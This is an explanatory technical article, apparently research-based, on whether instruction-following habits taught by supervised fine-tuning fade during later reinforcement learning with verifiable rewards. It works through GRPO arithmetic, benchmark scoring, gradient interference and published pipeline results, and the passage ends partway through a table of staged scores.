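# How instruction following learned in supervised tuning fades during reinforcement learning that no longer trains it

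## What does supervised tuning teach about instructions, and what does later reinforcement learning reward?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. After this pretraining, the model writes fluently but does not answer questions reliably. For example, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a model that receives a question about the capital of France and continues with questions about Germany and Italy. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model useful.

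Instruction following means doing what a prompt asks about the form or content of the response, such as keeping to a length limit, writing in a given language or avoiding a forbidden word. Models learn to do this reliably mostly in post-training, which runs in stages. A late stage often rewards something quite different from what an early one taught, so a model might learn to respect word limits in the first stage and lose the habit in the last, even if no one trained against it.

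We can follow one prompt through the training pipeline: "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20? Answer in under 50 words and use no commas." The question is Lambert's, and the two constraints were added to it. The correct answer is 77.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with example responses, written by people or by other models, and train the model to reproduce the responses token by token. The quantity they minimise is

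$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^{(i)}|}\log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(i)}_t \mid x^{(i)},\, y^{(i)}_{<t}\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $N$ for the number of examples, $x^{(i)}$ for the $i$-th prompt and $y^{(i)}$ for its example response. The response has $|y^{(i)}|$ tokens, $y^{(i)}_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y^{(i)}_{<t}$ is everything before it. The model is also called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid b)$ is the probability it gives to $a$ after $b$. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to every token of every example response. Developers leave prompt tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write responses and not user questions.

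Suppose the example response reads "The primes below 20 add up to 77." Wherever a comma might have come, the example has another token, so each training step makes a comma slightly less likely in that context, which includes the words "use no commas". Over many examples with varied instructions, the model can learn to connect the absence of commas with that instruction. But the loss has no separate term for compliance, and an 80-word example would shape the model just as strongly. SFT teaches whatever regularities between prompts and responses the data contain, so developers deliberately include examples of instruction following. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly documented post-training recipe, includes a block of SFT data devoted to precise instructions.

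*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much SFT contributes. R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without SFT, satisfied 46.6% of the prompts in IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions. A related model that began with SFT on a few thousand conversational examples reached 71.7%.

### Preferences, then verifiable rewards

Many recipes continue with a preference stage, in which human or AI judges compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers use the verdicts either to train a reward model, whose scores are then used to train the language model, or to update the language model directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Because the judges compare whole responses, details such as commas affect the verdict only as far as a judge notices them.

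Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the judge with an automatic check. The model writes its own responses, a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. For the primes question, the program extracts the number marked as final in the response and compares it with 77. The score is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

Lambert prints a sample response that lists the eight primes, writes out each partial sum and earns the full reward. An outcome-only reward depends only on the final answer, so the same response would still earn 1 if the two constraints were added to the prompt, even though it contains thirteen commas and, if numerals count as words, exactly fifty words.

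In the form that Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, use for RLVR, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The first average is over prompts $x$ from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and responses $y$ sampled from the model, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)$ is the average of $\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$ over samples $y$ from $P$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $P$ puts more probability on outputs that are unlikely under $Q$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is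 usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of the RL stage, and the coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly moving away from it is penalized.

DeepSeek-AI set the KL penalty's coefficient $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty measured distance from a recent version rather than from the starting point. Lambert lists several reasoning recipes that drop the penalty altogether. Even when used, the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, so it is unclear how well it preserves behavior on other prompts.

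The other large difference from SFT, written $y\sim\pi_\theta$, is that RL learns from on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the current model. SFT learns from text that someone or something else wrote. (In real runs, the responses come from a slightly older version of the model. DeepSeek-AI, for example, drew 8,192 responses at a time and split them into sixteen batches for training.) *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats SFT as a special case of RL in which only an exact copy of the example is rewarded. In that view, every token of the response affects the score in SFT, while in outcome-only RLVR the score depends on a single number extracted from the response.

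GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm and the one used in *DeepSeek-R1*, compares responses to the same prompt with one another. DeepSeek-AI sampled sixteen per question. To calculate each response's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from that response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of sixteen responses reach the correct answer, 77, and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens in correct responses more likely and those in wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far a single update can go. If all sixteen are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward gives no signal for that prompt.

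Every token in a response gets the same advantage. The commas in a correct response get the same +1.73 as the digits of 77, and training makes every token in a wrong response less likely, even if the response followed both instructions. Whether these effects cancel out over many prompts depends on whether commas are correlated with correct answers.

Reasoning models write thinking text between a pair of markers, then answer text addressed to the user. "Answer in under 50 words" most naturally applies only to the answer text, since thinking text can run to thousands of tokens, but a user may also ask a model to think in French or to keep its thinking short. DeepSeek-AI rewarded R1-Zero equally for a correct final answer and for including the markers, and deliberately left the content of the reasoning unconstrained. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its thinking text, so DeepSeek-AI partly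 constrained the thinking text of its later model, R1, by adding a reward for the share of words in the target language. When it rewarded helpfulness, it scored only the final summary.

RLVR can reward instruction following, but whether it does depends on what the verifier checks. The *Tülu 3* training mix combines mathematics with instruction constraints, and DeepSeek-AI added general instruction data for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second RL stage. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, went furthest, with a reward that depends only on whether the response satisfies its constraints. Their 8-billion-parameter Tülu model rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They also report that models trained this way tend to put the constraint ahead of the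 task.

### How the benchmarks score an instruction

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built IFEval from 541 prompts and 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check without a judge model, such as word limits and a ban on commas. The strict score checks the response as written. The loose score checks eight versions, one for each combination of keeping or removing the formatting asterisks, the first line and the last line, and counts a pass if any version passes. This keeps an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it also produces some false passes, since cutting a line can bring an overlong response under its limit.

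Accuracy can also be counted by prompt or by instruction. Prompt-level accuracy credits a prompt only if the response meets all its instructions, while instruction-level accuracy credits each instruction separately. If a response to the primes prompt has 30 words and one comma, it meets one of the two instructions, so it scores 0 at the prompt level and 0.5 at the instruction level. On the strict check, GPT-4 in 2023 scored 76.9% at the prompt level and 83.6% at the instruction level. *DeepSeek-R1* reports prompt-level strict scores, *Tülu 3* prompt-level loose scores, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) instruction-level strict scores. Because papers differ in this way, results are safer to compare within a paper than across papers.

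IFEval has the opposite blind spot to the mathematics verifier. The bare response "76" passes both of its checks and earns nothing in RLVR.

Developers now train on IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction, so Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as writing two declarative sentences for every interrogative one. Like IFEval, it has strict and loose scoring. The finished 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. The gap does not measure overfitting alone, because the new constraints are harder as well as less familiar, but it does show that a model can score high on IFEval without being good at following instructions in general.

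Either benchmark can use one sample per prompt or many. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single response, which is what a user sees. Best@k, which many papers write as pass@k, is the share of prompts on which at least one of $k$ samples succeeds. If a model complies with a prompt one time in twenty, pass@1 for that prompt is 5%, while the chance of at least one success in 64 tries is $1-0.95^{64}$, or about 96%. *VerIF* (2025) measured both on IFEval for two models, one of them the Tülu 3 model after SFT, and found pass@64 more than 20% above pass@1. The models could therefore comply with many prompts on which they usually failed.

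### Three readings of a low score

Forgetting here means a fall in measured performance on an earlier behaviour after later training. This definition does not specify what happened inside the model. A low IFEval score after RLVR could mean that the model lost the ability, still has it but seldom expresses it, or never learned it, in which case there was no forgetting. The usual remedy in the literature is replay, or rehearsal, which means continuing to train on old tasks or data while learning the new one.

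| | Same model before the stage | Many samples after the stage | Brief retraining on instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Already low | Rarely complies | Slow gain |
| Present, seldom expressed | High | Low pass@1, high best@k | Quick recovery |
| Lost | High | Low even at large k | Slow gain |

A model's score just before RL is needed to tell whether RL caused a loss in instruction following. *TUDUM* (2026) describes a model tuned to think in Turkish, first by SFT and then by RL on mathematics only. Its IFEval score fell from 88.6% to 72.9% during SFT, and the best RL checkpoint scored 75.7%. The whole loss therefore came in the SFT stage, and RL may have recovered a little. The gain is uncertain because, with 541 prompts, a score near 75% has a standard error of almost two points, and 75.7% was the best of several checkpoints. R1-Zero's 46.6% doesn't show forgetting, since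 that model had no instruction tuning before RL.

Repeated sampling can distinguish the second row from the third, within limits. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) draws 256 samples per mathematics problem before and after RL, and counts a problem as forgotten if only the earlier model ever solves it. This is a stricter test than a fall in pass@1, but it doesn't prove the ability is lost, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 tries on average has a better than one-in-four chance of failing all 256. With instructions, repeated sampling can also make a model seem to follow an instruction that has no effect on it. Short answers often lack commas anyway, so a high best@k for "no commas" means little without samples from the same prompts with the instruction removed. Repeated samples are also often unavailable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* draws 32 responses per problem for a mathematics contest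 but only one per prompt for IFEval, which gives pass@1 but doesn't show whether the model would follow a failed instruction on another try.

Retraining can help show whether a model still has an ability when sampling leaves this unclear. If training on a few dozen instruction examples restores the old score, the ability was probably still there in some form. The test needs a control, which is a comparable model that never had the original instruction tuning and is trained on the same examples. If the control improves just as fast, the quick recovery shows only that the instructions were easy to learn.

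## How can a behaviour weaken when nothing is trained against it?

RLVR updates a model using only the prompts in its training set. If that set contains plain mathematics problems and no prompt with "use no commas", the trainer computes neither the reward nor the KL penalty on prompts with that instruction. Those prompts therefore contribute nothing to the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how the average reward would change if that weight increased slightly.

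A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so when RL makes one mathematics answer more likely, it also slightly changes what the model writes in response to other prompts. If the model were a lookup table with a separate row of numbers for each prompt, RL on mathematics would change only the mathematics rows, and instruction following could not change. Apart from weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step whatever the data, these shared weights are the only way for RL to change behaviour on prompts it never uses.

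### The effect of one update on an untrained prompt

Let $x$ be a prompt with an instruction, $y$ a response that complies with it, and $g_{\text{RL}}$ the gradient of the RL objective. After one step with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\approx\; \eta\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),\; g_{\text{RL}} \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for a dot product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The sum is positive if the changes that raise the reward mostly also make the compliant response more likely. *Beyond Forgetting* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approximation for the effect of one RL task on another. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives the exact version, in which the error is proportional to $\eta^2$ and to the curvature of the log-probability along the step. This error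 is small for a single RL step, but both gradients change over a run, so a dot product measured at the start may not hold at the end.

The optimizer also affects whether an RL update weakens compliance. Most developers use Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. In stable training, Adam moves every weight by a similar amount and keeps little more than the gradient's sign. In a model with two weights, the gradient for compliance might be $(1, -2)$ and the RL gradient $(3, 1)$. Their dot product is $3 - 2 = +1$, so a plain gradient step would make compliance more likely. Adam's step is closer to $(1, 1)$, whose dot product with the compliance gradient is $1 - 2 = -1$, so it makes compliance less likely. Published gradient similarities usually leave out this rescaling, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of training.

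In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) works out the formula token by token. The change in next-token probabilities at any prompt is a sum over the sampled training responses, each weighted by its reward and by the similarity between the two contexts. Part of that similarity is the dot product of the contexts' feature vectors, from which the model computes its next-token scores. Tomihari found that these vectors point in broadly similar directions even for different samples. Their average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. As long as the dot products are not negative, this part of the update raises a rewarded token more than any other token, whatever the context. A habit rewarded in mathematics thus partly spreads to unrelated prompts. The other part of the similarity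 depends on how the features change during training. It can distinguish between contexts, so the spread is not inevitable.

### Interference, conflict and practice

**Incidental interference** occurs when compliance doesn't affect the reward, but the dot product is still negative because the two behaviours need some of the same weights to move in opposite directions. These effects can differ in sign between training prompts and largely cancel out, but they can also accumulate. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), earlier work found that the relative influence of one input on another stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned, so a training prompt that weakens compliance may well keep weakening it.

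**Direct conflict** occurs when following an instruction lowers the reward. In the earlier group of sixteen responses to the primes question, now without its two constraints, the four correct responses each have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If eight of the sixteen have fewer than 50 words and two of those eight are correct, their advantages sum to zero and the reward creates no net push on length. If only one of the eight is correct, the short responses total −2.31 and the long ones +2.31, so training makes short answers rarer. Although no prompt asked for a short answer, this preference for length can carry over to prompts that do, because the model uses the same weights for both.

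The nearest evidence is in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026). They trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and general chat together and found that the two gradients often had a negative dot product. In separate runs on Qwen-2.5-7B, RL on mathematics after RL on chat sharply lowered the chat scores, while the reverse order lowered the mathematics scores less. The one-step formula is symmetric, so in a single plain step each task would change the other's reward by the same amount. The unequal losses show how far a full run, with different scoring scales, can depart from that symmetry. A negative dot product could also come from either conflict or interference. Establishing conflict would require comparing the rewards of compliant and non-compliant responses to the same mathematics prompts, which Cai and colleagues did not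 do.

**Incidental practice** has a positive dot product because the trained task exercises the same skill. Many mathematics verifiers need the final answer in a particular format, so RL rewards following at least one formatting instruction. This kind of practice seems common among reasoning tasks. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on ten algorithmic puzzles in turn and found that the cosine similarity between the tasks' gradients averaged 0.345 and was positive for 82.2% of pairs. Across five such sequences, some of them visual, later training lowered scores on earlier tasks by only 2.47 percentage points on average. The model improved on a puzzle about measuring water with jugs both before and after the stage that trained it on that puzzle. But all these tasks reward a correct final answer, so they resemble one another much more than they resemble an instruction to avoid commas.

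Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, seem to contradict this. They used RL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, logic and code, and found that the total weight changes were almost perpendicular across tasks, with cosine similarities around 0.00001. They infer that RL tasks hardly interfere with one another. However, they compared weight changes from separate runs, while Luo and colleagues compared gradients within one run. Perpendicular weight changes also don't rule out influence. In the same experiments, RL on mathematics raised science accuracy from 34.9% to 42.5%. The mathematics update's effect on science depends on its dot product with the science gradient, and two updates can both help science while being perpendicular to each other.

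Measured changes in instruction following, the subject of the next section, combine all three effects.

### A constructed example: choosing an opening

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model opens every response in one of two ways. Its default is to start working through the problem, and the alternative is to state the answer at once, which complies with the instruction "Give the answer first". Let $b$ be the model's preference for the default, measured as a difference in logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities), and let $w$ be the instruction's push towards the compliant opening. Then

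$$P(\text{default}\mid\text{no instruction}) = \sigma(b), \qquad P(\text{compliant}\mid\text{instruction}) = \sigma(w-b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Before RL, $b = 1$ and $w = 3$, so the model complies with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 88%. RL then trains the model on mathematics prompts without the instruction. Responses that work through the problem first are more often correct, so $b$ rises to 5 while $w$ stays at 3.

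| Preference for the default, $b$ | Default opening, no instruction | Compliant opening, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 12% |

Compliance falls from 88% to 12%, although the instruction still multiplies the odds of the compliant opening by $e^3$, or about 20. Half of this fall happens while the default opening's share of responses to training prompts rises from 95% to 99%, a change that someone watching the training samples could easily miss.

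The behaviour is still present after RL but seldom expressed, so percentages can mislead here. Before RL, adding the instruction raises the rate of compliant openings from 27% to 88%, a gain of 61 points. Afterwards it raises the rate from 0.7% to 12%, a gain of 11 points, and the instruction looks as if it has lost most of its effect. Repeated sampling gives a better picture, because at 12% per try the chance of at least one compliant opening in sixteen tries is 87%.

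In terms of the three cases, this is a direct conflict that arises on prompts without the instruction and carries over to prompts with it. The arithmetic would be the same if $b$ had risen through incidental interference.

RL raises $b$ only while the model still varies its openings. Advantages within a GRPO group add up to zero, so anything common to the gradients of all the responses cancels, as Zhu, Jin and colleagues point out. If all sixteen responses open the same way, the opening gets no net gradient, whatever follows it. (The cancellation is only approximate in versions of GRPO that divide each response's loss by its length.) Almost every group contains both openings at $b = 1$, but at $b = 5$ about 90% of groups contain only the default, so the preference nearly stops growing. RL also has few chances to reverse the preference at that point, because the model rarely samples the alternative.

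Real models have many possible openings, and instructions also affect what comes later, but early tokens can still matter a great deal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, cites evidence that the first generated token largely determines whether a model refuses, because the rest of the response depends on it. A later section covers evidence on the openings of thinking text.

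The example's biggest simplification is that RL raises a single preference for all prompts. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) shows that RL can teach a model different preferences for different prompts. The experiment gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct two types of arithmetic puzzle, one easier to solve forwards and the other backwards. After SFT on solutions that used either method at random, the model chose between them at random and solved about 80% of the puzzles. RL on harder puzzles, with a reward for the final answer only, raised accuracy to at least 95%, mainly by teaching the model which method suits which type. When 90% of the RL puzzles were of the forward type, the model used the forward method about 90% of the time and still solved nearly all the puzzles of both types. So a frequent habit doesn't have to displace a rarer one. But the reward could teach the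 model to tell the two types apart because both appeared in the RL data, and it can't do the same for prompts with an instruction that never appears there.

### When every response earns the same reward

Because GRPO measures each reward against the group's average, a prompt whose responses all earn the same reward contributes nothing to the task gradient. This becomes more common as accuracy rises. With sixteen responses per prompt and a 50% chance that each is correct, the rewards are almost never all the same. At 95% accuracy, 44% of groups are all correct, and at 99%, 85% are. If the RL data stays the same, most prompts eventually contribute no task gradient, which leaves fewer that could disturb instruction following.

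The disturbance may not fade as fast as those percentages suggest. When one response in sixteen is wrong, dividing by the small standard deviation gives it an advantage of −3.87, compared with −0.58 for a wrong response when twelve of the sixteen are wrong. Adam also adjusts to smaller gradients, so its steps shrink less than the gradient does. Late updates can therefore still be large, even though they come from fewer prompts. Developers who replace solved problems with harder ones also maintain the signal and its side effects.

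A zero gradient also doesn't reverse earlier changes. If compliance has fallen to 12% by the time the model solves every problem, the reward won't raise it again.

### How far RL moves the weights

If RL barely changed the weights, there would be little reason to expect side effects. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after each training stage. RL, which here includes preference methods such as DPO, left between 68.5% and 96% of weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Even after thousands of RL steps, 86% of R1-Zero's weights were unchanged. The changes were spread over nearly all layers. When the researchers repeated two of the runs and trained only the weights that had changed, they got almost the same models. They suggest that RL may preserve earlier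 abilities better than SFT because it updates far fewer weights.

Later work confirmed the contrast but largely explained it by rounding. Models usually run with weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each RL step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stay the same. For a weight of 0.02, the smallest change bfloat16 can represent is about 0.00008. At a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003, Adam needs roughly 26 steps in the same direction to produce it. Standard training also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small steps add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) traces the sparse weight updates of a 30-billion-parameter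 model to the same bfloat16 rounding in five RL settings.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a stricter test for unchanged bfloat16 weights and found 36% to 92% unchanged after RL, against 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Raising the learning rate removed most of the apparent sparsity. They don't attribute all of the sparsity to rounding, because separate RL runs from the same starting model changed many of the same weights, more than chance would explain. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained with 32-bit numbers instead. The sparsity vanished and performance stayed the same, so those models' performance did not depend on sparsity.

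Even without the rounding, RL seems to change the weights less than SFT does. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, the total weight change had an average length of about 0.03 after RL and 7.4 after SFT. Those runs trained small added matrices (a method called LoRA) on one 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the ratio may not hold for full training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, found that models drifted less during RL when the preceding SFT had given more weight to text the model was likely to write itself. Studies disagree on whether RL rotates the main directions of the weight matrices less than SFT does. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues report that it does, but Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, a working draft, found almost identical rotations in models trained on a card game.

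Even a small change to the weights can sharply reduce compliance, as in the opening example, where compliance collapses after a single number changes. The effect depends on how far the weights move in directions that affect compliance, which neither the share of changed weights nor the total distance measures. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in a small image classifier. Three measures of total weight change explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, and some runs showed substantial forgetting after small changes. KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96%.

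### Forgetting as mistaken task inference

A model has to work out from the prompt what kind of response it calls for. One can describe this as a mixture,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{T} P(T\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x,T)$$

where $T$ ranges over tasks such as "solve this in the usual way" and "solve this, answer first". Training on one task can raise $P(T\mid x)$ for that task on prompts that belong to another. The model then seems to have forgotten the second task when it has only misread the prompt. This idea goes back to Kotha and colleagues (2024), whom Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, credit with showing that a different prompt can restore capabilities that seemed lost.

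The opening example fits this description. Before RL, the odds without an instruction favour the usual task over the answer-first task by $e^1$ to 1. The instruction counts as evidence that multiplies the odds of the answer-first task by $e^3$, so that task becomes the favourite by $e^2$ to 1. RL raises the starting odds for the usual task to $e^5$ to 1. The instruction still multiplies the odds of the answer-first task by $e^3$, but the usual task now stays ahead by $e^2$ to 1.

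Experiments on factual knowledge support the distinction between misreading a task and losing the ability to do it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model learned one set of facts, then a second. At various points during training on the second set, the experimenters retrained the model for one pass on half of the first set and tested it on the other half. Retraining restored accuracy to nearly 100% within the first 150 steps on the second set, and to 96% at the end. Since the test facts were not in the retraining data, the model must have retained them.

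Palit and colleagues show how stored facts can become inaccessible. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, then on new people whose answers resembled those in only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly returned without any further training on it, and then slowly declined. In a simplified model, the new training first shifts the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. This adds the same bias towards the new answers for every old fact, while the old facts mostly keep their ranking relative to one another. Subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse in the transformer. The later, slow decline was lasting and came from changes specific to each fact.

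The common shift is the rise in $b$, and lasting damage would be a fall in $w$. If $w$ fell from 3 to 1 while $b$ stayed at 1, compliance would drop to 50%. To tell the two apart, one can measure the log-odds of the compliant opening with the instruction and subtract the log-odds without it. The difference stays at 3 if only $b$ has changed and shrinks if $w$ has fallen. After RL, the compliant opening appears only 0.7% of the time without the instruction, so reading the probabilities directly from the model is better than estimating them from a few hundred samples.

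Both experiments used supervised training on facts, so they show that this kind of forgetting can happen, but not that RL on mathematics causes it. If RL on mathematics does cause it, the loss should be largest on prompts that look most like the RL data. The model would then ignore "use no commas" more often in a mathematics problem than in a request for a poem, and rewording the problem to look less like the training data should restore some compliance. If the model had instead lost the ability to avoid commas, compliance would fall on the poem as well, and rewording the problem would help little.

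## Does instruction following fall when reinforcement learning rewards only other tasks?

On average, instruction following mostly doesn't fall. In the published runs that test a model just before and just after RL on mathematics or code, pass@1 on instruction benchmarks usually stays level or rises. The large falls come from further SFT, or from RL whose reward partly conflicts with the instructions.

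Every study so far lacks some part of the experiment needed to answer this question. That experiment would take a model that learned to follow instructions in SFT, score many responses per prompt, train the model by RL with a reward that doesn't depend on following instructions, and score it again.

### Two base models trained on mathematics

Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) report the most informative measurements in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL on the 7,500 MATH training problems, rewarding only a correct final answer. Before and after RL, they drew 32 responses to each IFEval and IFBench prompt and checked whether each one followed the prompt's instructions.

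| Model | Benchmark | Change in pass@1 (points) | Change in best@32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

After RL, a single response was more likely to comply, but on more prompts all 32 responses failed. Both can happen if the model improves on prompts where it often complied and stops complying on prompts where it rarely did. In an invented benchmark of 100 prompts, suppose the model complies on 20 of them half the time before RL and 85% of the time afterwards. This adds 7 points to pass@1 but almost nothing to best@32, since 32 tries at 50% nearly always include a success. On another 12 prompts, the model complies 5% of the time before RL and never afterwards. This lowers pass@1 by only 0.6 points, but it lowers best@32 by 9.7,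 because 32 tries at 5% include a success 81% of the time. If nothing else changes, pass@1 rises by 6.4 points and best@32 falls by 9.7, close to the real IFEval result for the Qwen3 model.

The prompt counts fit this explanation. Prompts with 1 to 31 successes became rarer, while prompts with 0 successes and prompts with 32 both became more common.

Whether this counts as forgetting depends on the measure. A user who asks once is, on average, more likely to get a compliant response. On the prompts that dropped to zero, compliance became rare, but 32 failures don't prove that it disappeared. RL may have made the model's responses less varied. If it doubled the log-odds of compliance on every prompt, a 70% chance would become 84% and a 5% chance would become 0.3%, which is the same kind of split. These comparisons all used a temperature of 0.7. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature,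 which makes responses more random, could show whether the rare compliant ones come back.

Wei and colleagues also measured where in the response the change occurred. They ran the original model's responses through the models before and after RL and compared the next-token probabilities at each position using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that ranges from 0 to about 0.69. For the Qwen3 model on IFEval, the divergence averaged 0.139 at the first token and 0.0015 after the 63rd. RL on mathematics had therefore changed how the model began its responses to prompts that were not in the training data. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first-token change was larger on IFEval (0.174) than on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition (0.134). The constructed example of openings assumed this kind of spread through shared weights, but the measurement doesn't show that the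 new openings caused the changes in compliance.

Each training run in the study used a single random seed, so the 32 samples per prompt measure variation between responses but not between runs. The changes have the same sign for both models on both benchmarks, which gives the result some support, but a gain of 1.6 points on IFBench's 300 prompts could easily be noise.

The more important limit here is that both models started RL without instruction tuning by SFT, so they had no SFT-taught habit to forget. A base model often fails to answer the prompt at all, and RL on mathematics may teach it to answer and then stop. That would raise compliance and could hide a loss. A model that has been through SFT already answers and stops, so the same RL might raise its compliance less and leave the loss visible. Wei and colleagues also trained a model by RL on instructions and then by RL on mathematics,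 but they report only mathematics results for the second stage.

### An SFT habit that RL replaced

Wei and colleagues followed one habit from SFT through RL, but with the tasks reversed. They gave Qwen3-8B-Base a short round of SFT on 50 correct mathematics responses, then 100 steps of RL that rewarded compliance with instructions. Throughout, they tracked whether the model began its answers to AIME problems with step-by-step working ("To solve…") or stated an answer at once ("Answer:…").

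Four versions of the model went through RL. Two had learned only step-by-step openings, one with gentle SFT and the other with five times the learning rate and twice as many passes over the data. A third had learned from a mixture of openings and opened 88.5% of its responses step-by-step when RL began. The fourth, a control, had learned only direct answers. By step 100, all four opened every response with a direct answer. The control had done so from the start, so RL replaced the SFT habit in the other three.

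The habit disappeared late in the RL run. The gently tuned version opened with a direct answer only 3.3% of the time at step 70, but every time at step 100. The stronger SFT didn't make the habit last longer. A steady drift in the underlying preference could produce this late change, as in the constructed example of openings. A habit that looks stable for most of an RL run may therefore be close to disappearing.

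RL directly opposed the SFT habit here, since RL on instructions pushed the model towards the competing opening. The result shows how quickly an SFT habit can disappear when RL trains against it, but not how long one lasts when the reward doesn't depend on it. The SFT was also very light, with at most 60 gradient steps, so the effects of ordinary instruction tuning might last longer.

### Instruction scores at each stage of a pipeline

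Some developers publish scores after every training stage, which provides a different kind of evidence. Their models have been through SFT, but the developers usually add instruction data again later, so the comparison can only use scores from before that addition.

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three models with SFT and then five RL stages, one domain at a time. Two of the models always think before answering, while the third, "unified" model can answer with or without thinking. Each cell below gives the strict prompt-level IFEval score, then the IFBench score, both averaged over eight responses per prompt.

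| Stage | Instruction training? | 8B thinking | 8B unified | 14B thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Yes, within a broad mix | 66.3 / 23.2 | 70.8 / 21.2 | 69.8 / 24.3 |
| RL from human feedback | General prompts, no instruction checker | 45.5 / 23.9 | 50.1 / 24.5 | 56.2 / 25.6 |
| Instruction RL | Yes, with a checker | 83.3 / 42.1 | 90.4 / 40.5 | 81.3 / 40.4 |
| Mathematics RL | No | 84.7 / 39.8 | 92.1 / 40.4 | 84.3 / 41.0 |
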